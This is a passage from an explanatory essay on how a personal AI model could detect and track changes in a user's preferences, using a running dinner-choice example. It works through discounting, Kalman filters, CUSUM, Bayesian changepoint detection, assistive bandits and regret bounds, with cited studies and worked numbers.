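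For the sudden switches from helpfulness to safety, the experimenters calculated the discount factor from the true change point, which an assistant would not know. The judge-switching tests used a fixed 0.95, so they are better evidence for the method. In all the tests, the "people" were reward models or blends of national survey results, and training happened once, on stored data, so they don't show how well discounting follows one person who keeps changing while the assistant is in use. The budget in the theory poses a similar problem, since nobody can know in advance how far Ruth's tastes will move this year.

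NS-DPO keeps the same reference model throughout. *ATLAS* (2026), which trains language models over many rounds, argues that a fixed reference can cause error to accumulate at a constant rate under drift. Replacing the reference regularly can keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof covers a linear model with a fixed set of responses and omits the check that the working system uses to accept or reject each new reference.

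*ParetoBandit* (2026) uses discounting in a running system that routes each request to one of several language models, whose quality and price can change without notice. As a side effect, a router that gives uncertain options a bonus starts retrying rarely used models, even expensive ones, because their quality becomes more uncertain as the evidence about them fades. Similarly, a restaurant Ruth disliked in January could return to her suggestions in June only because the evidence had faded. This would be a useful check if her tastes had changed, but a nuisance otherwise.

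Some such checking is necessary, because discounting old evidence helps only if new answers give information about the preference that changed. *PEARL* simulated ten users whose tastes reversed completely, with the same ten options always on offer. A learner that kept choosing the option it rated highest scored 0.71 after two updates, while choosing at random scored 0.78. The learner found out that its old favourites had become poor choices but got no evidence about the alternatives.

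### One discount factor for every preference

Discounting everything at the same rate also erases evidence of preferences that haven't changed. If Ruth mentions once in January that she never eats pork, and the assistant uses a memory of 14 answers, the remark has about 1% of its original weight sixty answers later. A memory that short may be necessary for tracking her taste for spice, but it is too short for her rule about pork. *RAIE* (2026) describes a similar problem in recommender systems built on language models, where retraining from scratch to catch up with drift can disrupt stable preferences the system has already learned.

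*PEARL* estimates that if a learner describes a user with 128 features and only five have changed, uniform discounting has to add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as a method that targets those five, assuming the evidence is about equally strong for every feature. The paper's method increases the learner's uncertainty only about the combination of features behind an error larger than that user's recent average. If a user who liked short answers starts to want long ones, the learner's uncertainty increases for length but not for formality.

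The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. The learner picked one of four responses for a user and saw only that response's rating. After initial training, the experimenters inverted every rating from half the users. The average rating at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
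| Best restart rule | 0.621 |
| No added forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

The sliding windows and the stronger discount did worse than adding no forgetting. But unlike Ruth, no user in the experiment had some preferences that changed and others that lasted, because each affected user's ratings reversed completely. The knowledge lost to uniform forgetting was largely about the other half of the users, who hadn't changed. An assistant with one user has no such group to protect, and the experiment didn't test whether selective forgetting helps within one person's tastes.

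The result also depended on ten passes through the same interactions. After a single pass, selective forgetting did not significantly outperform a learner that always chose the response it rated highest. When the drift was gradual and then stopped, the selective step added only 0.002 to the final score.

A simpler remedy for a single user is to keep a separate memory for each group of preferences, which in a Kalman filter means giving each group its own step variance. Tastes in spice might have a step variance of 1% of the noise variance, which gives a memory of about ten answers. For willingness to take risks, which changes over years, a step variance a hundred times smaller would give a memory of about 100 answers. A few months of one person's answers are little evidence of how fast each of her tastes changes, but data from many users could supply sensible starting values.

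### Preferences that come back

Forgetting old answers is the wrong response to a preference that will return. Suppose Ruth wants mild food on weekdays, at 2 on the seven-point scale, and spicy food at weekends, at 6. A discounted average with a memory of 14 answers stays near 3 all week, which is one point too hot on weekdays and three points too mild at weekends. With a memory of two answers, the estimate follows her more closely but always late, so it is about four points too mild on Saturday and three points too hot on Monday. If the assistant keeps separate averages for weekdays and weekends, the only remaining error comes from noise.

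In *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*, Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built HyperBandit+, a recommender based on this principle. It divides the week into 35 periods, five per day. In records of visits in New York, people go to offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings, gyms and churches on weekend mornings, and bars or home at night. Methods that detect sudden changes can perform erratically on such data, because each weekend looks like a change of taste.

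HyperBandit+ predicts the reward of offering an item with features $c_a$ to a user with features $c_u$ in period $p$ as

$$r(u,a,p) = c_a^{\top}\,\Theta_p\,c_u$$

The matrix $\Theta_p$ holds the preferences for that period. A neural network takes the period as input and produces the matrix, so each Saturday morning the recommender returns to the preferences it learned for that time without relearning them. Feedback continues to update the network. Shen and colleagues report higher total reward than competing methods on real-world datasets.

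Dividing the evidence by period leaves less data for each one. With 35 periods, each occurs once a week, so a separate average with a memory of 14 answers would need more than three months of data. HyperBandit+ reduces this problem by using one network for all periods, so that what it learns about one can inform another. It also uses a language model to fill in missing details about users and items and to simulate interactions before the recommender goes live. This matters because half the users in the data made fewer than nine visits in the first week. But the simulated interactions reflect the language model's predictions for people like Ruth, so they help least where she is unusual.

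Longer cycles are harder to learn. A weekly pattern repeats about 26 times in six months, but an assistant needs more than a year with Ruth before it can see her taste for soup return even once. Until then it cannot tell a seasonal taste from a lasting change, so it should set the old evidence aside without deleting it.

Many recurring preferences depend on circumstances. Ruth may care about cost at the end of the month and about speed when she is late. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies such shifts with a method called Dynamic Preference Inference. A neural network uses the last few states of the environment to produce a probability distribution over preference weights, which represent how much each of several objectives currently matters. The agent draws a few candidate sets of weights from this distribution, picks the set with the highest predicted value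 and acts on it. A penalty in training keeps the weights near a default unless the recent evidence is strong.

In one test the agent had to reach the end of a maze while deadlines shortened, hazards spread or energy ran low. It succeeded in 59% of runs, while agents with fixed or hand-written weights almost never did. In a simpler task, where it stood in a queue and weighed fairness against hunger, it succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 25% for the best competitor. Three recent states were enough for good results, but one was not. This very short memory works because the current situation, such as an approaching deadline, shows which objective matters.

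These agents were pursuing their own simulated goals, not serving a person. Picking the weights with the highest predicted value is reasonable for an agent that must set its own priorities, but it would be a poor way to infer Ruth's. Cao and colleagues deliberately discourage putting weight on objectives that are currently out of reach, so if the assistant could easily find cheap restaurants but not quiet ones, the rule would favour the conclusion that she cares about price. An assistant would need Ruth's own choices and corrections as evidence of what she wants in each situation.

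*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes that assistants that learn through conversation work at several timescales at once. The immediate context guides the next reply, patterns within a session reveal temporary goals, and the long record captures lasting traits. Under this scheme, "nothing heavy on Thursday" would affect one dinner but not the assistant's record of Ruth's general tastes. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) provides a test of whether language models can separate temporary preferences from lasting ones. Its 10,000 entries are built on dialogues that each imply either a stable preference or one tied to the situation, without labelling it for the model.

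## Telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

Ruth has been picking curry over lasagne on four nights out of five. Tonight she picks lasagne. If her preference has just flipped, so that she now picks lasagne on four nights out of five, tonight's choice had an 80% chance. If nothing has changed, it had a 20% chance. This choice is therefore four times as likely after a flip as without one. But if her preference flips only once every 300 dinners on average, the chance that it flipped just before this dinner is still only about 1%.

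The assistant should barely react to one lasagne. Its reaction to several should depend on how fast Ruth's preference changes and how noisy her answers are, neither of which it can observe directly.

### Movement and noise call for opposite responses

The Kalman filter in the spice example took as known both the step variance $q$ of the preference and the noise variance $s^2$ of the answers. The newest answer deserves more weight when the preference moves faster and less when the answers are noisier. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, Piray and Daw (2021) call these two quantities volatility and stochasticity, and simulate a learner that has to estimate both. For the values they used, the formula gives these weights once the filter has settled.

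| Step variance | Noise variance | Weight on the newest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 50% |

Only the ratio matters, so tripling both variances leaves the weight at 50%.

Estimating them is hard because both make Ruth's ratings jump around more. The time between answers helps to separate them. If she rates spice on two nights that are $k$ nights apart, the variance of the difference between her ratings is

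$$2s^2 + kq$$

Noise adds the same variance to the difference between two ratings however far apart they are, while drift adds more with each night between them. Suppose the difference between Ruth's ratings on consecutive nights has a variance of 2.01. Her tastes might hardly move ($s^2 = 1$, $q = 0.01$), or they might swing widely ($s^2 = 0.5$, $q = 1.01$). For ratings ten nights apart, the variance would be 2.1 in the first case and 11.1 in the second. The newest answer should get a weight of 9.5% in the first case and 73% in the second.

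Piray and Daw's learner keeps many candidate pairs of values for movement and noise, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and favours the pairs whose filters predicted the answers well. In simulations it estimated both values correctly, learning faster when there was more movement and slower when there was more noise. Piray and Daw then disabled each half of the learner in turn, and each time one of these responses reversed. A learner that treated noise as small and constant attributed all the extra variation to movement, so it sped up when the noise increased. A learner that treated movement as small and constant slowed down when the movement increased.

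An assistant that underestimated the noise in Ruth's answers would therefore follow them most closely in the weeks when she was too tired to answer carefully. If it fixed the noise variance at 0.5 when the true value was 1, and attributed the rest of the night-to-night variation to changes in her tastes, it would give each new rating 73% of the weight. Its typical error would be about 0.76 points instead of 0.31. An assistant that underestimated how much her tastes moved would be slow to revise its old estimate when they changed.

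The pattern of surprises matters as well as their number. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then gave some of them a few tones with no shock. When the shock later became stronger, those rats learned the new level faster. In other experiments, animals rewarded after only half of the signals took longer to stop expecting the reward once it ended. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results. A break in a long regular pattern raises its estimate of movement, whereas outcomes that were mixed all along raise its estimate of noise. Similarly, three lasagnes after months of nothing but curry are a stronger sign of a changed preference than three lasagnes from someone who has ordered one every few nights all year.

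People can make this distinction, but many get it backwards. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 people to locate a hidden bird from the bags of coins it dropped. The bird moved, and wind blew the bags off course. On average, people adjusted their guesses more when the bird moved more and less when the wind was stronger. But 349 of them adjusted more when the wind was stronger, and 315 adjusted less when the bird moved more. Only 526 clearly showed both correct responses, and the rest met none of the criteria for these groups. The average pattern also appeared in a second experiment with yes/no outcomes.

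Yes/no choices also make it hard to tell a weaker preference from noisier answers. If Ruth starts answering carelessly, her choices might go from 80/20 in favour of curry to 60/40, just as they would if she had come to like curry less. Such carelessness can lower curry's share towards half but not below it, so if lasagne becomes and remains her usual choice, something other than random error has changed.

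### Counting surprising answers

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, looks for such a shift by keeping a running score. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a remedy for older tests that judged each observation separately. A test of that older kind would be useless for Ruth's dinners because it would either raise an alarm at every lasagne, which means every fifth night, or never raise one.

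CUSUM compares two explanations of each answer. For an answer $x$, let $f_0(x)$ be its probability under the old preference and $f_1(x)$ its probability under the new one. The score $W$ starts at zero and changes after each answer by

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln \frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

If the test is for a flip from 80/20 to 20/80, each lasagne adds $\ln 4$ to the score and each curry subtracts $\ln 4$. Dividing by $\ln 4$ turns the score into a count that goes up by one for each lasagne and down by one for each curry, but never below zero. Before a flip, the count stays near zero because most nights are curry nights. After a flip, it rises on most nights.

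Suppose the assistant sounds an alarm when the count reaches 5. Ruth's next ten choices are curry, lasagne, curry, lasagne, lasagne, curry and then four lasagnes. The count runs 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the alarm sounds on the tenth night. Without the floor at zero, a hundred nights of curry would build up a large negative count, and Ruth would have to choose lasagne for months to cancel it out.

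The count also helps date the change. It was last zero after the third dinner, so the preference most likely flipped just before the fourth. The assistant can keep the answers from the fourth dinner on and discount the older ones instead of starting over.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With the level at 4, the assistant would raise a false alarm about once in 560 comparisons while Ruth's preference stayed the same, and would need 6.1 comparisons on average to notice a flip. At 5, false alarms fall to one in 2,265 and the delay rises to 7.8 comparisons. No method can avoid this trade-off, but Xie and colleagues report that a slight variant of CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case average delay for its rate of false alarms, provided the probabilities before and after the change are known.

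### How many weeks a change takes to show

Weak preferences take much longer. For a preference that flips from $p$ to $1-p$, with about one false alarm allowed per 1,000 comparisons, the standard formula for the average delay is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln 1000}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The denominator is the average evidence from one comparison after the flip. It is about ten times smaller for a 60/40 preference than for an 80/20 one, so the formula gives 85 comparisons for a flip from 60/40 to 40/60 and 8 for a flip from 80/20 to 20/80.

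The estimate of 85 comparisons is too high because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The alarm level used for that estimate would produce about one false alarm per 22,000 comparisons in the 60/40 case. An exact calculation, using the alarm levels that come closest to one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons, gives 40 to 45 comparisons. How long this takes depends on how often Ruth faces the choice.

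| Change in Ruth's choices | Formula | Exact average | At one comparison a day | At two a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 to 20/80 | 8 | 6 to 8 | About a week | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 60/40 to 40/60 | 85 | 40 to 45 | About six weeks | 20 to 23 weeks |

Simulations in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) support the lower figures. With about one false alarm allowed per 500 comparisons, the average delay was 5.7 comparisons for the strong preference and 31 for the weak one. Delays for the weak preference had a standard deviation of about 22 comparisons, so some flips took twice as long as average to detect.

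If the assistant misses a flip in a weak preference, Ruth loses less reward each night, but the mistake lasts longer. On the Bradley-Terry scale, she loses about 1.4 units of reward each time she gets the wrong dish if her preference is 80/20, and 0.4 if it is 60/40. By the time the alarm sounds, she has lost a total of 8 to 11 units with the strong preference and 16 to 18 with the weak one.

These calculations also assume that the assistant knows how often Ruth chose curry before the flip and how often she chooses it afterwards. Ross and colleagues tested what happens if it doesn't. Their method needs neither figure. For each possible date of the change, it compares the share of yes answers before and after with a standard significance test, and it reports a change if the largest difference is too big to be chance. When the flip came after 300 answers, this method was almost as fast as CUSUM.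 When it came after only 50, the delay for the weak preference was 84 to 97 comparisons, depending on a setting of the method, because 50 answers are too few to establish the old preference accurately. CUSUM was no faster when both of its assumed probabilities were off by 0.1; it took 89 comparisons. At two comparisons a week, Ruth's first 50 answers would take about six months, and a flip in a weak preference at that point could go unnoticed for most of another year. The added delay is small for strong preferences, since Ross and colleagues' method needed only 7 to 8 comparisons even when the flip came after 50 answers.

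The more preferences an assistant tracks, the more false alarms it gets. If it compared each of the 52 preferences in the study of planned events once a week, and one in 1,000 comparisons gave a false alarm, it would get a false alarm about every 19 weeks. By that study's estimate, real large changes occurred every seven to fourteen months, so more than half the alarms would be false.

### Weighing every possible date of the last change

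With a CUSUM alarm, the assistant keeps its old estimate at a count of 4 and abandons it at 5. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that shifts the estimate gradually. It assigns a probability to every possible "run length", the number of answers since the last change, and updates these probabilities after each new answer.

Each run length has its own record of Ruth's choices since the last change. If the last change was 100 dinners ago, the record might be 80 curries and 20 lasagnes. If it was just before last night's dinner, the record is one dish. From each record, the assistant calculates how likely Ruth is to choose each dish next. After she chooses, it multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability it calculated for her choice from that run length's record, so run lengths that predicted well gain weight. It then allows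 for a new change by moving a fraction $H$, called the hazard, of each run length's weight to a run length of zero, and the remaining $1-H$ to a run one answer longer. Finally, it rescales the weights to add up to 1. To predict the next dinner, it averages the predictions from all run lengths using these weights.

Suppose the assistant starts out certain that Ruth's preference didn't change during those 100 dinners, and expects a change once every 300 dinners. It has no idea what a new preference would be, so it considers every share of curry from 0% to 100% equally likely after a change. Ruth now picks lasagne several nights in a row.

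| Lasagnes in a row | Probability that her preference has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 95% |

After five lasagnes, the assistant gives a sixth a probability of about 60%. This is between the 24% it would predict if it were certain nothing had changed and the roughly 85% if it were certain something had. It can start offering lasagne before it is sure, and it keeps its old record in case Ruth goes back to curry.

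A hazard of one change in 300 dinners is probably too high for one pair of dishes, because it is close to the rate that the study of planned events suggests for large changes of any kind. But an assistant that overestimated the hazard fourfold would reach its conclusion only about one lasagne too early, because each further lasagne multiplies the odds of a change by three or four.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on well-drilling measurements, stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. They assume that what comes after a change is independent of what came before, which is a poor assumption for recurring preferences.

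*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method for detecting changes in what a human teammate is trying to do. The method estimates the person's reward function from short windows of behaviour and uses each estimate to update a belief about that function. It reports a change of intent when one belief differs sharply from the last, and smaller differences let it follow gradual drift. It tracked changing rewards in a simulated environment, and a simulated robot that used it improved the team's performance. Behaviour in such a task usually gives more evidence per minute than dinner choices do, so estimates from short windows of Ruth's dinners would often differ sharply because of noise alone.

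### Asking the same question twice

All these methods rely on whatever evidence arrives, but an assistant can also seek evidence by repeating a question after a few days, as researchers do to measure noise.

Suppose the assistant offers Ruth the same choice between curry and lasagne twice in one week in January and twice in one week in June. If she has an 80/20 preference, her two answers from the same week disagree 32% of the time, whether or not her preference flips in the spring. A January answer and a June answer also disagree 32% of the time if her preference hasn't changed, but 68% of the time if it has flipped. Disagreement within a week is therefore the baseline, and any extra disagreement between January and June is evidence of a real change.

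One such set of answers proves little, and even 25 repeated questions would leave the baseline uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The assistant can better estimate how consistent Ruth is in general by pooling repeated answers from many different questions. The comparison hardly works for weak preferences, since a 60/40 preference produces 48% disagreement between answers within a week and 52% between answers from before and after a flip. If the assistant asks again within minutes, Ruth may repeat the answer she remembers, and the guests who made her choose lasagne the first time will still be there to influence her.

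Psychologists learned the value of such a baseline from a long dispute about whether choosing something makes people like it more. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* traces the standard experiment to Brehm's work in the 1950s. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item typically goes up and the rejected item goes down. The usual explanation was that people adjust their preferences to justify a difficult choice.

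In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the same result would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. If Ruth gives curry and lasagne 5 points each and then picks lasagne, she probably already liked lasagne more, and her first ratings put it slightly too low and curry slightly too high. When she rates them again, these errors will tend to disappear and the ratings will move apart. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the values used earlier to estimate noise in the study of planned events. If Ruth always chose the dish she truly preferred, that dish would score about 0.9 points higher on average in the second ratings, even though the first ratings were equal and her tastes had not changed.

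Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rate the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have influenced either rating. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, they moved apart at least as much as in the usual order, so there was no evidence that choosing had changed anyone's preferences.

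Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical proof in Chen and Risen's paper is incorrect as stated, although a version of the result still holds. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two other replies. One is that the artefact shrinks as choices become more random, because a random choice reveals little about earlier errors in the ratings. The other comes from experiments in which people only believed they were choosing, and their preferences still shifted even though the "choice" contained no information about their tastes. Choosing probably changes preferences a little, but the standard experiment cannot show how much without the reordered control.

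An assistant can easily repeat this mistake. It learns most by asking Ruth to choose between dishes it believes she likes equally, and these are the cases where it is most likely to be wrong about which one she prefers. If her later ratings favour the dish she picked, the assistant may conclude that her tastes have changed when it has only corrected its own earlier error.

### Direct questions, life events and related preferences

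The assistant could also ask Ruth whether she has gone off curry. If she answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, one answer provides about as much evidence as three ordinary comparisons for an 80/20 preference, and as much as 33 for a 60/40 preference. Direct questions are therefore most useful for weak preferences, where ordinary comparisons take longest to reveal a change.

Questions also work well with CUSUM, which gives the assistant a reason to ask. For the 80/20 preference, the assistant could ask at a count of 3 instead of waiting for an alarm at 5. It would then ask Ruth an unnecessary question only once in 135 comparisons, and it would notice a flip after 4.5 comparisons on average instead of 7.8. Ruth would wrongly confirm a change in only one of twenty such cases, so false conclusions would be about as rare as before. The gain is greater for the 60/40 preference. Asking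 at a count of 5 would mean one unnecessary question in 74 comparisons and would cut the average delay from 40–45 comparisons to 16.

The 95% is an assumption, and it would be too high for preferences that Ruth has never thought about or hasn't noticed changing. But asking her directly can also reveal why she chose differently. The answer "My brother is staying and hates spice" rules out a change of taste, which no number of dinner choices could do while he is there.

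Knowing about a life event helps the assistant set the prior probability that a preference has changed. The corrected estimate from the study of planned events implies that a new experience has about a 4% chance of greatly changing any given preference that the person expected it to affect. If Ruth has just started a new job with long hours, the assistant can raise the hazard for her dinner preferences from one in 300 to one in 25. Three lasagnes in a row then raise the probability of a change to 52%, compared with 11% in an ordinary week. The assistant should return the hazard to normal once the event has had time to take effect, and leave it unchanged for preferences that the event is unlikely to affect. Otherwise it would be too quick to infer changes in every busy month.

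An assistant can detect a change faster by combining evidence from related preferences. If Ruth gives up meat, her choices of burgers, restaurants and recipes should all shift at about the same time. Six related 60/40 preferences, each compared twice a week, give the assistant 12 comparisons a week. If all six flipped together, it could detect the change in about four weeks instead of more than twenty.

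A simple total fails if only two or three of the six preferences change, as was typical in the study of planned events. The unchanged ones would then subtract at least as much from the total as the changed ones added, and the alarm might never sound. It is better to keep a separate count for each preference that cannot fall below zero, and then add up the counts. Unchanged preferences then add a little random variation but cannot cancel out the evidence from the ones that changed. The assistant also needs a sensible idea of which preferences belong together, because each unrelated one it includes makes false alarms more likely or requires a higher alarm level.

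### People who are still finding out what they like

Ruth's choices can also change without noise or a changed preference, because she is still trying things. When a Korean restaurant opens nearby, she might order a different dish every week for two months and then settle on one. A change detector would flag a series of preference changes, though what she enjoys has stayed the same.

In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, a robot helps someone who is learning in this way, but the robot does not see how well each option turns out. The person asks for an option in each round, and the robot may provide a different one. The robot can therefore get the person to try something they would have overlooked, which an observer could not do.

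A robot that assumes people already know what they like can make matters worse. Chan and colleagues considered a person who always asks for the option with the best average so far, and a robot that always provides what the person has requested most often. Suppose Ruth's first bibimbap is bad. She stops asking for it, the robot takes her requests for noodles as proof that she prefers them, and neither of them ever tries bibimbap again. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases this happens with nonzero probability, so the team keeps losing reward however long it continues.

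They also proved that a simple remedy works if the person most often asks for the option that has turned out best so far. The robot provides every option again from time to time, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise provides the one requested most often. The share of rounds with an inferior option, including these trials, then falls towards zero. Ruth would still have to accept some dinners she did not ask for.

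In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, how much a robot helped depended on what it assumed about the person. One simulated person picked at random 10% of the time and otherwise repeated whatever had worked best so far. A robot trained for this way of learning raised the person's total reward by 2.1, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option lowered it by 4.0. With that assumption, the robot left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than if they had no help.

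The people who learned best alone were not always the easiest to help. A person who keeps an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one does poorly alone, because even the best option sometimes disappoints. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last result was good or bad. With the robot's help, this strategy earned 3.5 units of reward less than always choosing the best option, nearly matching the best unassisted strategy, which fell 3.2 short. The robot had to be able to override requests to achieve this, and the advantage shrank in versions of the game where the person's own choices took effect. The people in these experiments were simple programs, and real people probably learn in less regular ways.

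Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that an observer can sometimes learn more from a beginner than from an expert. In their simplest example, one button usually delivers an apple and another usually delivers a banana, but each sometimes delivers the wrong fruit. If both buttons deliver each fruit half the time, an expert knows this and has no reason to prefer either one, so the expert's choices reveal nothing. A beginner presses one, gets an apple, and presses it again if they like apples or tries the other if they don't. The observer sees the fruit and the next choice, and can infer the beginner's taste from them. The expert reveals more when the buttons are reliable.

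The observer must know that the person is learning. In a larger simulation, a person moved around a small grid, with 25 possible reward functions. After watching 181 attempts, an observer that treated the learner as an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. Its inferences were worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did much less harm, and an observer that assumed some reasonable form of learning usually did far better than guessing.

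These results partly justify discounting old evidence. An assistant with a fixed-preference model would misread Ruth's orders from her first weeks at the Korean restaurant more than her later ones, and discounting reduces their influence. But discounting also discards information. If the assistant recorded which dishes she tried and whether she ordered them again, it could learn from how her choices changed.

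How much an assistant could in principle learn about a person's preferences depends on how that person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees a learner's choices but not the rewards, which stay fixed. The paper first assumes only that the learner's static regret per round falls to zero over time. If the observer then always predicts that the best option is whatever the learner chose last, its total loss exceeds the learner's by at most one round's worth of reward.

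The assistant still cannot learn Ruth's full reward function. If she orders bibimbap every time, she has no regret whether it is the only dish she enjoys or she enjoys every dish equally. Her orders are identical in both cases, so no method can tell them apart, however many orders it uses. An assistant that knew only her best option would not know what to order if the restaurant ran out of it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained a stronger result for a learner whose choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry model and whose reward estimates approach the true rewards over time. The observer counts how often the learner picks each option and estimates the rewards from the logarithms of those shares. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The observer must know how strongly the learner's choices respond to differences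 in reward, and it can recover the rewards only up to a constant added to all of them. The guarantee is also much weaker when the learner rarely picks some options. Some finer guarantees about how closely the observer can match the learner's pattern of choices are still conjectures.

Inconsistent choices make a changed preference hard to detect, but they also let us estimate how strong a preference is. If Ruth picks bibimbap over noodles 73% of the time, the model estimates the difference between them at one unit of reward. If she picks it every time, the difference could be any size.

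## Regret guarantees when the best choice keeps changing

The Kalman filter, CUSUM and Bayesian change-point detection all start from a model of how Ruth's preferences change and how noisy her answers are. Regret theory needs no such model. Its theorems limit how much worse a learner can do than a standard of comparison, for every possible sequence of preferences, even one an opponent designs to make the learner do badly. How useful such a theorem is to Ruth depends on the standard and the size of the limit.

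The strongest results assume that the assistant learns after each round how well every option would have done. This is reasonable if the assistant offers one of two dishes and Ruth then says which she would have preferred, but less realistic if the menu has fifty dishes.

### Ten dinners under each measure

Suppose that over ten nights Ruth wants curry, curry, lasagne, curry, curry, lasagne, lasagne, lasagne, curry and curry. The assistant always offers the dish she has wanted most often so far, and curry if there is a tie. It therefore offers curry every night and is wrong on nights 3, 6, 7 and 8. With a loss of 1 for each wrong dish, its total loss is 4. Offering any single dish every night would not have given a lower total, so the assistant's static regret is zero.

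Tracking regret compares the learner with the best sequence that switches at most $m$ times:

$$\text{tracking regret}_m = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{\substack{u_1,\dots,u_T\\ \text{at most } m \text{ switches}}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t)$$

Dynamic regret drops the limit on switches and compares the learner with any chosen sequence $u_1,\dots,u_T$:

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t)$$

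Adaptive regret keeps a fixed standard but applies it to the stretch of nights where the learner looks worst:

$$\text{adaptive regret} = \max_{1 \le r \le s \le T} \left( \sum_{t=r}^{s} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{a} \sum_{t=r}^{s} \ell_t(a) \right)$$

| Measure | Standard of comparison | Assistant's loss | Standard's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Curry every night | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tracking, one switch | Curry for five nights, then lasagne | 4 | 3 | 1 |
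| Tracking, two switches | Lasagne on nights 6 to 8, otherwise curry | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dynamic | The right dish every night | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Adaptive | Lasagne, judged on nights 6 to 8 only | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Strongly adaptive regret, or interval regret, takes the same maximum separately for stretches of each length. Here it is 1 for single nights and 3 for stretches of three nights, which means the assistant was wrong three nights in a row. It is zero for stretches of eight nights or more.

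If Ruth tapped the wrong button on night 3, an assistant that kept offering curry did the right thing, but dynamic regret still counts it as a mistake when the comparison is with the best dish on each night. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, warn that comparing a learner with each round's best choice can encourage it to overfit to noise. The formula also allows comparison with a more sensible sequence, such as the dishes Ruth really wanted, and a bound that holds for every sequence covers that one too.

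No learner can have low regret against every sequence of choices. If Ruth chose between two dinners each night by tossing a coin, any assistant would be wrong about half the time, while the best sequence in hindsight would never be wrong. Useful bounds must therefore grow with the amount of change in that sequence, which theorists measure by counting switches or by adding up the distances between consecutive choices.

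### Fixed Share

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth developed an algorithm called Fixed Share for tracking regret in 1998. The learner gives each of $N$ options a weight and picks an option with probability equal to its weight. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the update in two steps. The learner first shrinks each weight according to the option's latest loss and rescales the results to add up to 1:

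$$v_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly one loss counts. The learner then takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the options:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

Without the sharing step, an option that keeps losing takes a long time to recover. If Ruth wants curry for 100 nights and $\eta = 1$, the weight of lasagne falls to about $e^{-100}$. If she then switches to lasagne, the two dishes regain equal weight only after another 100 nights. Sharing stops the weight of lasagne from falling below $\alpha/N$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it levels off at about 0.8%. After the switch, each night of lasagne roughly triples the weight while it is small, and it reaches 37% after four nights and 61% after five.

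The fraction $\alpha$ plays much the same role as the hazard in Bayesian change-point detection, but the Fixed Share guarantee doesn't require Ruth's changes to follow any probabilistic model.

If the learner sets $\eta$ and $\alpha$ to suit $T$ rounds and $m$ switches, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that its expected tracking regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T(m+1)}{2}\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{eT}{m+1}\right)}$$

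which is of order $\sqrt{Tm(\log T + \log N)}$. Over a year of nightly dinners with two dishes and one switch, the bound is about 50. The assistant would therefore make at most 50 more mistakes on average than an adviser who knew both dishes and the exact night of the switch. With ten dishes the bound rises only to 56, because the number of options enters through a logarithm.

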